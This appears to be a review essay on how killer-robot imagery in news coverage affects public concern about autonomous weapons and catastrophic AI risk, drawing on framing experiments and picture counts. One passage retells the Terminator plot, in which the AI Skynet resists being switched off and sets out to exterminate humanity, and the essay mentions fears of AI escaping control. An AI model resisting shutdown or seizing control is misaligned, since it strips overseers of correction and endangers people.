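# How media imagery shapes public concern about AI risks and autonomous weapons

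## The dispute over killer-robot pictures

News organisations often use pictures of robots from science-fiction films to illustrate stories about military robots and the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control. Researchers, campaigners and defence officials disagree about how these pictures affect viewers. Some fear that the pictures spread needless alarm, others fear that they make a serious subject look silly, and a few doubt that they have much effect.

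Coverage of a 2014 United Nations meeting illustrates the dispute. From 13 to 16 May, delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva to discuss weapons that could choose and attack targets on their own. It was the first multilateral meeting on the subject, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", an allusion to the second *Terminator* film, with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a similar headline and an image from *The Terminator*. A few outlets chose Cylons, the robots of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. The political scientist Charli Carpenter described these choices in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), a record of the meeting by the coordinator of the Campaign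 to Stop Killer Robots, lists more such headlines, including "Puny humans meet to decide fate of killer robots" in The Verge, and a TIME story that paired the robots with zombies. By contrast, UN News' *UN meeting targets 'killer robots'* (2014) carried a photograph of an official in a suit, speaking.

The official's account is closer to what happened at the meeting. Delegates discussed how much control people should keep over targeting and whether the laws of war already cover such weapons. One invited expert, Paul Scharre, cautioned them against anthropomorphising machines. World Book's *Killer Robots on the Agenda* (2014) noted that they did not discuss the films' scenario of robots bent on human extinction.

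News stories still use film-style robots, but they now also use photographs of real weapons. When the treaty's members met again in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, showed a strike drone flying near the front line in Ukraine. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, previewed the same talks for JusticeInfo.net with a stock image whose file name begins "killer-robots-army". Two stories don't establish a trend, but photo editors have an easier choice today than in 2014, when most delegations believed nobody had yet built such weapons.

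### Two subjects and one robot

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Bächle and Bareis quote a similarly worded definition from the US Department of Defense in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Campaigners and many newspapers say "killer robot", but a weapon doesn't need legs or a face to fit the definition. Bächle and Bareis point out that people have applied the term to drones, ships, ground vehicles and even computer viruses.

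In a 2015 radio interview, WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter*, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell explained how autonomous weapons differ from ordinary drones. A person steers a drone, looks through its camera, and decides what is a target and whether to fire. An autonomous weapon would do all of this itself. Russell's borderline example was a sentry robot in the Korean demilitarised zone, which needs human permission to shoot in one mode but not in the other. Ernst and Bächle (2019), in *Autonomous weapons*, observed that experts have never agreed where an automatic weapon ends and an autonomous one begins. The Phalanx gun, which fires automatically at incoming missiles, has been around since the early 1980s.

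Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. "Existential risk" is the part that includes human extinction or permanent loss of control. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug reduced the case for worry to two steps: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. People disagree about how likely this is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, guests on *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), believe that an AI far beyond human ability would necessarily end humanity, while many prominent people in technology are sceptical.

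The two subjects also differ as political questions. Autonomous weapons are a class of objects, and the debate about them centers on one remedy, a treaty. Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and other states blocked a negotiating mandate in November 2026, and governments settled for two more years of drafting without deciding whether the resulting text will be binding. Catastrophic AI risk is a possible outcome, and the people who fear it propose many remedies, including technical research, safety tests, licensing, a pause and a permanent halt. Pollsters can ask a simple question about banning autonomous weapons, but they have to pick a remedy before they can ask a similar question about catastrophic risk.

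A still of the robot from the *Terminator* films can illustrate an article about weapons that kill without a human decision or one about an AI that turns on its makers, because the films contain both. A computer network called Skynet takes over American strategic defence from human decision-makers. When they panic and try to switch it off, it fights back and sets out to exterminate humanity, with armed robots doing much of the killing. Some journalists merged the two subjects. The IBTimes UK article *Terminator 2* announced the 2014 weapons talks by describing a plot in which computers become conscious and start killing people.

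Yet autonomous weapons and catastrophic AI could each exist without the other, since a cheap drone can recognise faces without great intelligence and an AI could cause a catastrophe without a body. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argued that this sort of confusion had often derailed the debate about superintelligence, since most serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising and worry about an AI that is indifferent to people rather than hostile.

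### Four claims about the picture's effect

Behind the complaints lie different guesses about readers, and these guesses predict different results.

The alarm hypothesis is that killer-robot pictures frighten people without good reason. Carpenter collected several versions of it from the weapons debate. Greg McNeal of Forbes accused the campaign for a ban of "scare-mongering", and Keith Wagstaff of NBC News asked whether hysteria might hold back technology that could save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks such weapons could one day spare civilians, spoke of "pathos" and "hype". These critics were mostly attacking the campaigners' language, and only indirectly the photo editors. AI researchers have complained more directly about the films and the stills. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published when a new film in the series came out in 2019, Yoshua Bengio objected that the films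 give an incoherent picture of how AI works. The article compared their effect to what *Jaws* did to people's opinion of sharks.

Part of that objection rested on how little AI could do in 2019. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, called fears of general AI unrealistic because progress was confined to very specific skills, which is no longer true. Experiments with readers can test whether a picture raises fear, but not whether that fear is *unreasonable*, because that depends on the technology. Some advocates would welcome the fear. skluug thinks the comparison with *Terminator* is broadly accurate and should help, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord on two films about asteroid impacts that coincided with growing political support for tracking asteroids.

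According to the dismissal hypothesis, killer-robot pictures make people write the issue off as fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued on a podcast in 2021 that films had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of vengeful robots and a lone time traveller will conclude that the whole idea is ridiculous. skluug replies that Skynet acts from self-preservation, not loathing, and that advocates who deny any resemblance to the Terminator films and then describe something very like them will only confuse people. By Carpenter's account, disarmament groups at first turned away the scientists who asked them for help with autonomous weapons, partly because they expected the public to treat the subject as science fiction.

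A third possibility is that the pictures misdirect concern, so that readers may end up just as worried as before, but about the wrong thing. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, argued that talk of Terminators hides the software that already sorts data, helps to choose targets and advises commanders. Others say it hides the people behind the machines. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a warning from the philosophers Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the autonomy of the humans who drive the harm. Joanna Bryson, another of the BBC's interviewees, wanted journalists to photograph the cubicles where developers work.

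Ernst and Bächle give an example of how misdirection might be useful to a government. A 2018 Chinese position paper described autonomous weapons as impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any existing weapon meets that definition. Ernst and Bächle presume that the purpose was distraction, but this is an inference about motive. The document also concerns diplomats' definitions, so it is weak evidence about newspaper readers. To test whether readers are misdirected, a researcher would have to ask what they imagine an autonomous weapon to be and whom they hold responsible for it, because asking how worried they are would not detect the effect.

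Killer-robot pictures may have little effect on public concern. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) doubted that films had produced this concern. She suspected that stories of robot uprisings had become politically popular because people were already uneasy about machines that kill. She and Kevin Young later ran a survey, described in Good Authority, and concluded that references to killer robots do not sway the general population, although keen science-fiction viewers may be an exception. Carpenter had a stake in the dispute, since Wareham's report lists her in the campaign's 2014 delegation as a consultant to one of its member groups. That is a reason to read her defence of the campaigners with some care, but less reason to doubt a randomised comparison. A bigger limitation is that the survey varied the wording and order of questions rather than pictures.

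Russell belongs partly in this camp. He told his interviewer that journalists print pictures of the Terminator whatever he talks about, but that he thinks people know the difference between science fiction and reality. Two years later he was promoting *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, by saying that its technology "is not science fiction", according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Stuart Russell?* He evidently thought a more realistic picture was worth making.

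### Terms for testing the claims

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and so suggests what the problem is and what should be done. An article about a new military drone might focus on the soldiers it will keep out of danger. This is a social progress frame, which presents a technology as solving problems and improving lives. Another article might focus on the risk that the drone will stop responding to commands. This is a Pandora's box frame, which presents a technology as something that may escape control and end in disaster. A visual frame presents an issue in this way through a picture. A science-fiction picture, meaning a film still or an image in the style of one, such as a red-eyed humanoid robot, would normally carry the Pandora's box frame even if the article beside it were cheerful.

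Priming means bringing an idea to mind shortly before a question, which may influence the answer. A still from a film could plausibly work this way, because most readers need only a reminder. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had not seen any of several films about AI.

In a survey experiment, researchers divide respondents into groups at random, show the groups different words or pictures, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the material. Carpenter and Young randomly varied the order of the questions for their 1,000 respondents. Half answered questions about films before giving their view of autonomous weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards, so only the first half had been thinking about the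 films when they gave their view.

Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose readers rate their worry from 1 to 7, and the standard deviation is 1.5. If those who saw a robot average 4.8 and those who saw a plain photograph average 4.5, then d is (4.8 − 4.5) ÷ 1.5 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small.

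A main effect is the average effect of one factor, in this case the picture. An interaction occurs when that effect depends on another factor, such as the accompanying text or the kind of reader. This distinction matters for the little-effect hypothesis. If a still from a Terminator film raised worry by half a point among film enthusiasts and lowered it by half a point among an equal number of people who find the films silly, the main effect would be zero even though the picture had affected both groups.

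### Concern, urgency and policy support

Writers on this subject often say that a picture "raises concern" as if that settled what people will want done. Three separate outcomes are in play, and a survey needs a question for each:

- Concern is how worried people are: "How worried are you, from 1 to 7, that autonomous weapons will kill civilians?"
- Urgency is how soon people want a problem dealt with, or how highly they rank it: "Which of these should the government deal with first: prices, jobs, climate change or autonomous weapons?"
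- Policy support is whether people back a particular measure: "Do you support or oppose an international ban on autonomous weapons?"

A reader who sees an alarming robot might move from 4 to 6 on the question about worry but still name prices as her main concern, because the robot looks like something from the distant future. She may also oppose a ban as firmly as before, because she expects other countries to cheat. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, reasoned in a similar way. Reynolds recounts that he asked how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". He used the film image to express a fear of falling behind.

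The gap between concern and urgency may be wider for catastrophic AI risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that existential risk is not a primary concern for most people, who worry more about tangible matters such as job loss. A message could therefore make extinction seem more frightening without raising its priority. Changes in policy support are also hard to interpret without knowing what the policy does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which framing AI as technological progress raised support for related policies and framing it as a risk lowered it. Lower support may mean more caution about AI if the policy promotes it, but less if the policy restricts it.

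### Common pictures and changed minds

Much of the argument over killer-robot pictures starts from how many of them there are. Researchers establish this through content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of what a sample of texts or pictures contains. It can show that an image is common, or that one newspaper prints it more than another, but it does not measure what readers think. Researchers have sometimes conflated media content with public opinion. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analysed New York Times articles from January 1986 to June 2016 and treated them as a proxy for public opinion because no comparable record of opinion goes back that far.

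It would be rash to infer public feeling about AI from the tone of news coverage. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites the newspaper analysis, which found coverage consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, alongside a British survey in which most of eight common stories about AI aroused more concern than excitement. The countries and questions differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

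Public worry could also lead to more frightening pictures. If people are already nervous about armed machines, an editor who wants clicks has good reason to choose a frightening robot, and pictures and worry will increase together even if the pictures change nobody's mind. The BBC's article on the *Terminator* films ended with the question of whether readers would have clicked on it without its killer-robot photo. A click shows that a picture caught someone's attention, but to learn whether it changed an opinion, researchers have to show people the same article with only the picture varied and compare their answers.

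## How a news picture could change a reader's judgement

Experiments of that kind are scarce on any subject. *Effects of Visual Framing in Multimodal Media Environments* (Geise and Xu, 2025) reviewed 552 articles on visual framing from 1979 to 2023 and looked closely at 72 empirical studies of its effects. The shortage is worse on climate change. *Visualizing climate change in the media* (Bravo, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 124 publications and counted 73 uses of manual content analysis but only three experiments.

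Most existing experiments concern wars, climate change and advertising. They can't settle how people react to a picture of the Terminator, but they test the general theories that critics of killer-robot pictures rely on and usually don't name.

Those theories start from the differences between pictures and words, which O'Neill (2017) describes in *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery*. People recognise a picture because it resembles something they have seen before, but they have to learn what a word means. Pictures also have no grammar for cause and effect. A writer can state that scientists predict hotter weather, but if an editor placed pictures of a scientist, a graph and a blazing sun in a row, some viewers might think that scientists were trying to alter the sun. People also tend to treat a photograph as a direct record of events and forget that someone chose the angle and left things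 out.

Readers have to supply the claim that governments should sign a treaty, or that an AI may escape control, because a picture of an armed robot can't express either one. They draw it from the headline, the article or what they remember of films.

### Attention and memory

The least controversial effect is that people notice pictures. *A Clearer Picture* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015) cites eye-tracking research in which readers most often entered a newspaper page through a picture, and memory research in which people recalled pictures better than words. If this were the only effect, a killer-robot picture would bring more people to an article and help them remember it, without pushing them for or against autonomous weapons. It might also make the issue seem more urgent, since people tend to rank an issue higher when the news makes it prominent, but an equally striking photograph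 of a real drone should do the same.

A picture that attracts attention doesn't necessarily persuade. In *Meta-Analysis on Visual Persuasion*, Seo (2020) averaged the results of 20 comparisons from 12 studies, with about 2,500 participants, in which one group read a text with a picture and another read the text alone. The average correlation between having a picture and being persuaded was 0.055 (a Cohen's d of about 0.11), which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The correlation was slightly higher for photographs, at 0.077. It was 0.185 for positive pictures, but several of those came from advertisements, where the picture shows something people might want. In one study of news stories, the correlation was 0.146 for a negative picture and −0.05 for a positive one, and neither differed reliably from zero.

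Seo left out studies that compared one picture with another. This limits how far the average applies to the killer-robot dispute, because an editor usually chooses between a film still and another picture, rather than between a film still and no picture.

More vivid material isn't always more persuasive either. NewsLab summarises a 2018 experiment in which Powell and his co-authors gave 923 Dutch adults news about refugees as an article or a video. Those who read the article had stronger intentions to help.

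### Emotion, with and without a text

A picture might also make readers feel something before they have thought about the subject, and they may then use that feeling as a shortcut to a judgement. On this theory, the kind of emotion matters as much as its strength. Powell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read a neutral text about the 2005 London bombings and then saw photographs of either the victims or the terrorists. The photographs evoked sympathy, fear or anger, and each emotion predicted support for particular policies. A still of a Terminator shows an attacker and no victim, so it should produce more fear than sympathy and make readers want to keep away from the machine more than to help anyone.

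Powell and colleagues' own experiment is the most useful here because it separated the picture from the text. They chose the conflict in the Central African Republic, which few participants knew much about, and analysed the answers of 1,082 American adults. One picture showed victims and the other armed militants. One version of the article stressed the obligation to protect civilians, another the risks of intervening, and a third was neutral. Some participants saw only a picture, some read only an article, and the rest saw one of the six combinations of the two. All then rated their support for military intervention from 1 to 7, and how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate, sign a petition or protest.

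| What people saw | What differed | Outcome | Average with victims or obligation | Average with militants or risk | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | Picture | Support for intervention | 4.43 | 4.09 | 0.26 |
| Article only | Article | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.57 | 0.08 |
| Both | Article | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.43 | 0.22 |
| Both | Picture | Intention to donate | 2.92 | 2.60 | 0.21 |

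(The d values are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.)

When people saw only a picture, the choice of picture changed their support for intervention by about a third of a point, while the choice of article hardly mattered for people who only read one. When people had both, the article affected their opinion and the picture had no detectable effect on it, though the picture still affected how willing they were to donate.

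Powell and colleagues conclude that text drives opinions and pictures drive behaviour. The claim about opinions is better supported. The picture's effect across all four intended actions together was not statistically significant (p = 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven), so the claim about behaviour rests mainly on the question about donating. Effects were also a little harder to detect for articles alone than for pictures alone, because each article-only group had fewer than 60 people and each picture-only group had more than 110.

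The emotional explanation is plausible but less well supported. People who saw the victims reported more sympathy, and those who felt more sympathy supported intervention more. But researchers cannot randomly assign sympathy, and people who sympathise easily may favour intervention anyway. *Framing fast and slow* reports two further experiments, on different political issues, which suggest that people process pictures more automatically than text. Automatic processing doesn't necessarily make emotional appeals more persuasive than reasoned ones. *The influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 133 samples from 22 countries, found the two about equally effective in individualistic societies and emotional appeals more effective in collectivistic ones. It did not look at pictures specifically.

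If Powell and colleagues' results held for AI, a picture of a robot beside a newspaper article would add little to the article's effect on most readers' views on a ban. Someone who scrolled past the same picture on a phone without reading the article would be more easily influenced by it.

### When the picture and the article disagree

The 2014 coverage of the Geneva talks put pictures of film robots beside reports about diplomats. According to Geise and Baden, in *Putting the image back into the frame*, readers handle such a pair by selecting details from each part, decoding them, relating them to one another and combining them into a single meaning. Powell and colleagues found no interaction between picture and article, so matching the two did not strengthen their effect, as the researchers had expected it would. They had also expected the picture to prevail when the two conflicted, but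 it did so only on the intention to donate, while the article prevailed on the question of intervention.

Mismatches between pictures and text are common enough to matter. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to label the frames in 500,000 American news articles and their pictures. The picture and text often had the same frame, but there were many exceptions. In stories about war, the text more often focused on crime and foreign relations, while the pictures more often showed military equipment and people giving speeches. Readers of war news are therefore used to looking past pictures that don't quite fit the text.

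A film robot is a more extreme mismatch than a tank beside a story about diplomacy, so readers may stop trying to reconcile the picture with the text and trust the article less. The Central African experiment couldn't have detected this because both of its pictures came from real news coverage of the conflict.

### An example of an unfamiliar thing

Most newspaper readers have never seen an autonomous weapon, so a picture may give them their only idea of what one looks like, as well as affect how they feel about it. Exemplification theory, which Seo summarises, holds that people can't remember every event they hear about and so judge a whole class of events by a few concrete examples. A photograph makes a good example because it is concrete and easy to remember. If the picture shows RoboCop, a reader may think of autonomous weapons as armoured humanoids and not connect them with small drones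 or targeting programs.

This adds a mechanism to the misdirection hypothesis. It predicts that the picture will most mislead the people who know least about the technology.

Seo describes an experiment by Gibson and Zillmann in which readers perceived the greatest risk when a story included pictures of the danger. When participants in Powell and colleagues' study read an article without pictures, its wording changed opinions only among those who already knew a fair amount about the conflict, by 0.6 points. The pictures had an effect even without such knowledge. In *Images are not always worth a thousand words* (2017), a summary of his doctoral research, Powell nevertheless said that powerful images draw people into the news but don't completely win them over, and that their effect depends on the words and on what the audience already knows.

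Two people can also interpret the same picture differently. O'Neill discusses the 1972 Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth, in which some viewers see a small and fragile home that people ought to protect and others see human mastery of the globe. A picture of an armed robot could similarly suggest a danger to humanity or an advantage for whichever army owns it, and these readings lead to opposite views about a ban on autonomous weapons.

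### Fear without a remedy

Campaigners who use frightening pictures are making a fear appeal, an attempt to persuade people by showing them a harm. Researchers usually explain when fear appeals work with the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, a person who sees a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial, but if it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

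A smoker who is frightened of cancer tries to quit if she believes she can. An equally frightened smoker who believes she can't quit deals with the fear instead of the danger, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that doctors exaggerate. The model therefore predicts that a picture of a frightening robot will raise support for a treaty among readers who think a treaty would work, and encourage denial or resignation among those who don't.

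A large meta-analysis of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), summarised by Rode and Ditto (2021), found that fear had a robust positive effect on attitudes, especially when the message also contained information about efficacy. This supports the advice to include a remedy, but it does not support the view that frightening people generally backfires.

Research on climate pictures suggested a trade-off between making people feel that a problem is important and making them feel able to act on it. For *On the use of imagery for climate change engagement*, O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues (2013) asked workshop participants in Melbourne, Norwich and Boulder, Colorado, to sort a set of newspaper pictures twice, once by how important each made climate change feel and once by how able it made them feel to do something about it. Pictures of climate impacts ranked high on importance but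 low on ability to act, while pictures of future energy sources ranked high on ability to act. Few if any pictures ranked high on both. According to O'Neill's review, another team repeated the exercise in Germany, Switzerland and Austria with largely the same results.

Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman then tested the idea in a randomised experiment and did not find the trade-off. The University of Michigan's *Images in climate change stories spur readers to action* (2016) describes how 1,575 people read a news story with a picture of solar panels, a flood, a protest march or a smoking power plant, or with no picture. The text covered the impacts of climate change, actions against it, or both. According to O'Neill, the flood picture neither made the issue seem more important nor reduced people's sense that they could act. Compared with no picture, the solar panels increased that sense, which in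 turn increased people's intentions to act.

O'Neill suggests that the difference in method may explain the conflict, and that seems right. Sorting forces people to compare pictures, so a picture of a flood may rank low on "I can do something about this" simply because the same pile includes a solar panel. The workshops had no comparison group that saw no picture. They also asked people to reflect on how each picture affected them, which readers of a news site rarely do. The randomised experiment therefore deserves more weight on whether a frightening picture in a news story makes readers feel helpless.

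A reader who feels helpless may still support a policy. Feldman and Hart (2018), in *Is There Any Hope?*, showed a national sample of people pictures and texts that stressed either the causes and impacts of climate change or actions against it. Pictures and texts about action increased hope, and the texts also reduced fear and anger. Both hope and fear were linked to greater support for climate policies. According to the Society for Risk Analysis (2017), fear made conservatives in particular more willing to compromise. An encouraging article could therefore gain some support by raising hope and lose some by calming readers.

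The effects in this literature are small, and some of the best-known ones may not replicate. Voelkel and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, ran five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that these persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, under a plan the journal had accepted before they reported any results. Several worked, but the researchers stress that short messages can do little to increase support for climate action. The study tested messages in general rather than pictures, but there is no obvious reason to expect a single photograph to do more.

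### A picture that looks like fiction

The dismissal hypothesis needs a different mechanism, in which the reader treats the picture as a clue to the kind of story it accompanies. A film still may suggest that the editor found the subject amusing or that the danger is fictional. If so, the picture should lower readers' estimates of how likely the danger is, and perhaps their trust in the article, but it might not lower their worry by the same amount.

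The closest evidence outside AI comes from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change abruptly brings on an ice age. O'Neill reports that Lowe and colleagues (2006) found the film made viewers significantly more concerned about climate change, but also made them think that extreme events due to climate change were less likely. People who complain about alarm and people who complain about dismissal could therefore both be right about the same viewers. A survey that asked only about worry would have missed the second effect. However, Lowe and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the film's visuals, and watching a whole disaster film is very different from glancing at one still.

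Studies of climate photographs give the idea some indirect support. In *Climate visuals*, Chapman, Corner and colleagues (2016) found that people cared a good deal about whether a picture seemed authentic and credible. They also found that familiar climate pictures were easy to understand but attracted cynicism. The Terminator is also a very familiar image. weADAPT's *Climate Visuals* reports that the climate research involved 32 people in discussion groups in London and Berlin and 3,014 in an international survey. In a smaller sorting study, Hahn found that photographs did more than cartoons, simulations or data graphics to make people feel that climate change was important.

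Sober pictures may lower readers' concern. In O'Neill and colleagues' workshops, pictures of politicians strongly undermined the feeling that climate change mattered. UN News accurately illustrated the 2014 weapons talks with an official in a suit, but if the climate results apply, that picture would have made the issue seem less important to readers. O'Neill does mention one American study in which a photograph of leaders signing an agreement evoked positive emotions, so a picture of politicians achieving something may do better. An experiment that compared a picture of a Terminator only with one of a diplomat might seem to show that the Terminator raised concern when the diplomat had in fact lowered it.

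### From floods to robots

The climate and war results apply to AI only if readers respond to a picture of an invented robot much as they do to a photograph of a real event. They may not, because a photograph's influence comes partly from the belief that it records reality, and readers know that a still from *The Terminator* is fiction. But some readers may mistake a realistic computer-generated image of a robot for a photograph.

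Bravo and colleagues recount that climate communicators also lacked pictures in the 1990s, when the causes and effects of climate change were largely invisible. They relied on graphs and projections, which didn't resonate well in the media. Photographs of melting glaciers and polar ice changed this towards the end of the decade. Coverage of autonomous weapons may be changing in the same way now that editors can print photographs of real strike drones, although these don't show whether a person chose the target. Powell and colleagues' comparison of victims with militants is a reasonable guide for these weapons, because photographers can take pictures of both. No one can photograph human extinction before it happens, so for catastrophic AI risk the fictional disaster in *The Day After Tomorrow* is a closer parallel than photographs of real floods.

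Readers would also have to be about as open to influence as the people in these experiments. Powell and colleagues chose a conflict that most participants knew little about. Many people also know little about AI weapons, but years of films have made the Terminator so familiar that another picture of it may have no further effect.

The results on hope depend on having a remedy to show. Solar panels are familiar, and readers can connect them with a solution. A campaign against autonomous weapons could try a picture of a treaty signing. People who worry about AI catastrophe have no single remedy, and none of those they propose has an obvious photograph.

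## What pictures and frames news stories about AI carry

Researchers who have counted the pictures in AI news disagree about how common robots are, though critics of killer-robot pictures usually assume that such pictures are everywhere. In German newspapers, pictures of people far outnumber pictures of robots, but in a large online collection of AI news, robots are the most common type of picture. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted and where it looked.

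### People, robots and computers in German newspapers

The most detailed count covers six national titles in Germany: the newspapers Süddeutsche Zeitung, Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Die Welt, Die Tageszeitung and Die Zeit, and the magazine Der Spiegel. A team of German communication researchers collected illustrated print articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle. They found 125 articles with 150 pictures in 2019, and 464 articles with 668 pictures in the twelve months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

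Three coders tallied the objects in each picture, including people and robots. They also noted which kind of AI the article was about, and whether the picture, caption and headline presented AI as an opportunity, a risk or something else. They agreed well on the objects, scoring between 0.74 and 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

People made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% in the later period. Most appeared because the article was about them, and scientists, managers and artists were the most common. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. Among the computer pictures, ChatGPT appeared as often as computer chips.

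The researchers suggest that once journalists had used a chatbot, they began to think of AI as a program rather than a robot. This is plausible, but the stories also changed. In 2019, 11% of the illustrated articles mentioned generative AI (systems that produce text or images), compared with 54% later. An editor can illustrate a story about ChatGPT with a screenshot.

German editors chose robots for a smaller share of their pictures in the later period, but the proportion of those robots that were humanoid rose from about 80% in 2019 to 97%.

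The coders did not record whether a robot looked threatening, so a white plastic robot shaking someone's hand counted the same as a Terminator. The robot figures are therefore only an upper limit on how often these newspapers printed frightening robots.

### Seven percent of what?

The 7% figure is the share of robots among all the objects the coders listed (67 of 1,009), not the share of pictures that contained a robot. If each robot was in a different picture, robots appeared in 67 of 668 pictures, or 10%. If each of those pictures also belonged to a different article, 14% of the articles had a picture of a robot.

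| | 2019 | Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots counted | about 35 | 67 |
| Share of all objects | 16% | 7% |
| Share of pictures, at most | 23% | 10% |
| Share of illustrated articles, at most | 28% | 14% |

(The 2019 number of robots and the maximum shares are calculated from the published totals.)

The share fell on all these measures, but the number of robots nearly doubled because the newspapers published so many more articles about AI. A regular reader of all six titles would therefore have seen more robots after ChatGPT's release than before. The number is the better guide to the pictures' effect if each one influences readers separately, while the share is better if readers form their idea of AI from the overall mix of pictures they see.

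The choice of unit also explains part of the gap between the German figures and those in *Artificial intelligence in news photographs*, a 2019 comparison of the New York Times and China Daily. People appeared in 72% of the American newspaper's pictures and 85% of the Chinese one's, but these are shares of pictures rather than objects. If every photograph showed one person and one laptop, people would appear in 100% of the pictures but make up 50% of the objects. The comparison also concerned photographs, which tend to show people because nobody can photograph an algorithm. When the pictures did show an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot.

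### Why robots lead in one collection

Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *The thousand faces of images in AI news* that robots were the most common type of picture in their collection, and became more common between 2015 and 2019. This result best fits the critics' complaint. The pictures came from AITopics, a website where the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, gathers material about AI.

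An image-recognition network turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features, and a second program grouped pictures with similar numbers. The researchers interpreted the ten resulting groups as three visual frames. Pictures in the first frame made AI look solid and lifelike, which might make it feel closer to readers. Those in the second set humans and machines against each other, and those in the third used striking colours and symbols that might provoke an emotional reaction. The researchers inferred these effects from the pictures, without asking any readers.

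If pictures are sorted into ten groups, the most common type could make up little more than a tenth of them. Pictures of people may also be split among several groups, because a program that compares visual features will separate a close-up from a shot of a person on a stage.

*The gendered lens of AI* (Chen, Zhai and Sun, 2024) applied a similar method to AITopics pictures with a single face, which split the people across seven groups, including close-ups of well-known AI figures, side portraits, upper-body portraits and people giving presentations. If the people in Zhai and colleagues' collection were scattered in the same way, robots could be the largest single group even if the collection had far more pictures of people.

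Chen and colleagues extracted 95,833 pictures from articles published between 2010 and 2022, and software found human or human-like faces in 35,690 of them. Of the 28,199 pictures with exactly one face, the software classified 21,595 as human. By this rough count, the other 6,604 showed robots, cartoon characters and similar faces. They make up 23% of the single-face pictures but 7% of all the pictures.

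The match with the German 7% is a coincidence, since one is a share of pictures and the other a share of objects. The software misclassified 9% of test pictures, and the count of 6,604 excludes robots without a visible face. An author could still honestly write either that almost a quarter of the faces in AI news are not human or that 93% of the pictures contain no nonhuman face.

The sources differ as well. Only 39% of Chen and colleagues' single-face pictures came from mainstream news outlets. The rest came from technology sites, social media and other platforms, where an article is more likely to be about an actual robot. Their collection is a good guide to what people who follow AI closely see online, while the German count better reflects what readers of serious newspapers see in print. Neither covers tabloids well. The German team left them out because tabloids had published few illustrated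 articles about AI.

### The missing counts

The German count ends in October 2023, and no comparable count of pictures in AI news appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. More recent research has mostly examined words. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and 32% as neutral. A study of 404 Spanish- and Portuguese-language articles about social robots found that most presented the robots as carers and assistants, and few as a source of conflict.

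Nobody seems to have counted the pictures in stories about AI catastrophe alone, for any year. This is the most serious gap for the killer-robot dispute, because critics complain mainly about the pictures beside warnings, and a count of all AI news can hide them. Suppose that 5% of the 464 German articles from the later period had been about human extinction and that every one of them carried a Terminator. That would be 23 articles. The coders found 67 robots, so their results are compatible with a robot beside every extinction story, and equally with none. (Pictures of military AI raise separate questions, which the next section takes up.)

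AI-generated pictures are another unknown, because the German team did not count them separately. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* tested Stable Diffusion, then a new image generator, and found humanoids in over 90% of its pictures for prompts about AI. That is several times any plausible figure for printed news. An editor who replaced photographs with such pictures could bring the robots back, although newer generators may behave differently.

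### Better Images of AI and the gap between picture and text

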